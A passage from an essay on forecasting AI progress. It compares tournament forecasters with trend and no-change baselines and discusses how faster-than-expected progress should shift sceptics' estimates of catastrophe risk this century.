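The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, and there is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. These results are a reason to doubt that the outside view failed on AI and the inside view won.

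Both rules are outside views. A forecaster who extends a trend treats next year as one more member of a class of recent years and expects about as much progress as in those years, without asking how anyone will achieve it. A forecaster who says that new technologies usually take decades to matter uses a different class, other technologies. When AI improves faster than that forecaster expected, one reference class has predicted better than another. The concerned participants in 2023 relied on trends as well as theory, and several cited the rapid growth in the computing power used to train AI.

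The trend rule's success was measured across all 38 questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Simple rules do well on such questions, so its success doesn't prove that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

Forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend. Suppose a model scored 40% on a test last year and 50% this year. If scores rise by ten points a year, the score in three years will be 80%. If the share of wrong answers falls by a sixth each year, as it did this year (from 60% to 50%), the score will be 71%. Forecasters who include earlier years, or who measure the cost of each answer instead, will get a different forecast.

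Extrapolating a trend uses information that some other base-rate methods ignore. Davidson's semi-informative priors count every year without AGI as a failure, whereas a rising test score records partial progress. This advantage disappears for forecasts of takeover, because we have years of test scores but no series of partial takeovers that would show whether the risk is rising.

### From fast progress to catastrophe

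The sceptics of 2023 gave a median 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned participants' 88%. They still put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, because they thought that important tasks would remain for people, that robots would lag behind, that society would react to danger, and that killing everyone is hard. AI's high scores on a mathematics test don't refute these arguments.

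Speed does affect when the sceptics would expect bad outcomes from AI. The study asked about a wider set of these outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population, or a collapse in human well-being.

| Median chance of a bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in these thousand years | 30% | 40% |

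(Each row is the median of a separate set of answers, so the rows don't add up exactly.)

The two sides nearly agreed about the next thousand years and disagreed mostly about this century. If AI moves faster than the sceptics expected, some of the danger they placed after 2100 should come before it. The Olympiad gold medal came ten years before the superforecasters' date. If everything else the sceptics feared also came ten years early, and they spread the risk evenly within each period, their risk estimate for this century would rise only from 7.6% to about 8.8%. But the wait for the medal was also less than three years instead of the expected thirteen. If everything happened four times as fast as the sceptics expected, their estimate would be about 23%.

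The larger correction seems to favour the worried side too much, because AI can learn mathematics quickly while factories, laws and habits still change at their usual pace, and the sceptics based their estimates partly on that slower change. But the sceptics should still raise their risk estimates somewhat, and anyone who was calm mainly because they thought dangerous AI was centuries away should raise theirs a lot.

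The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that skill at ordinary forecasting would carry over to extinction. This result doesn't show whether it does, but it means we can't use the most accurate forecasters to choose between the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

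There is little evidence about anyone's accuracy over such long periods. Most studies of forecasting cover questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one exception, a 2023 study by Tetlock and others. In that study, experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation from base rates on at least some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than over short periods.

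More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have been badly wrong about AI's progress again, but judging their estimate of extinction risk will still require a separate argument.
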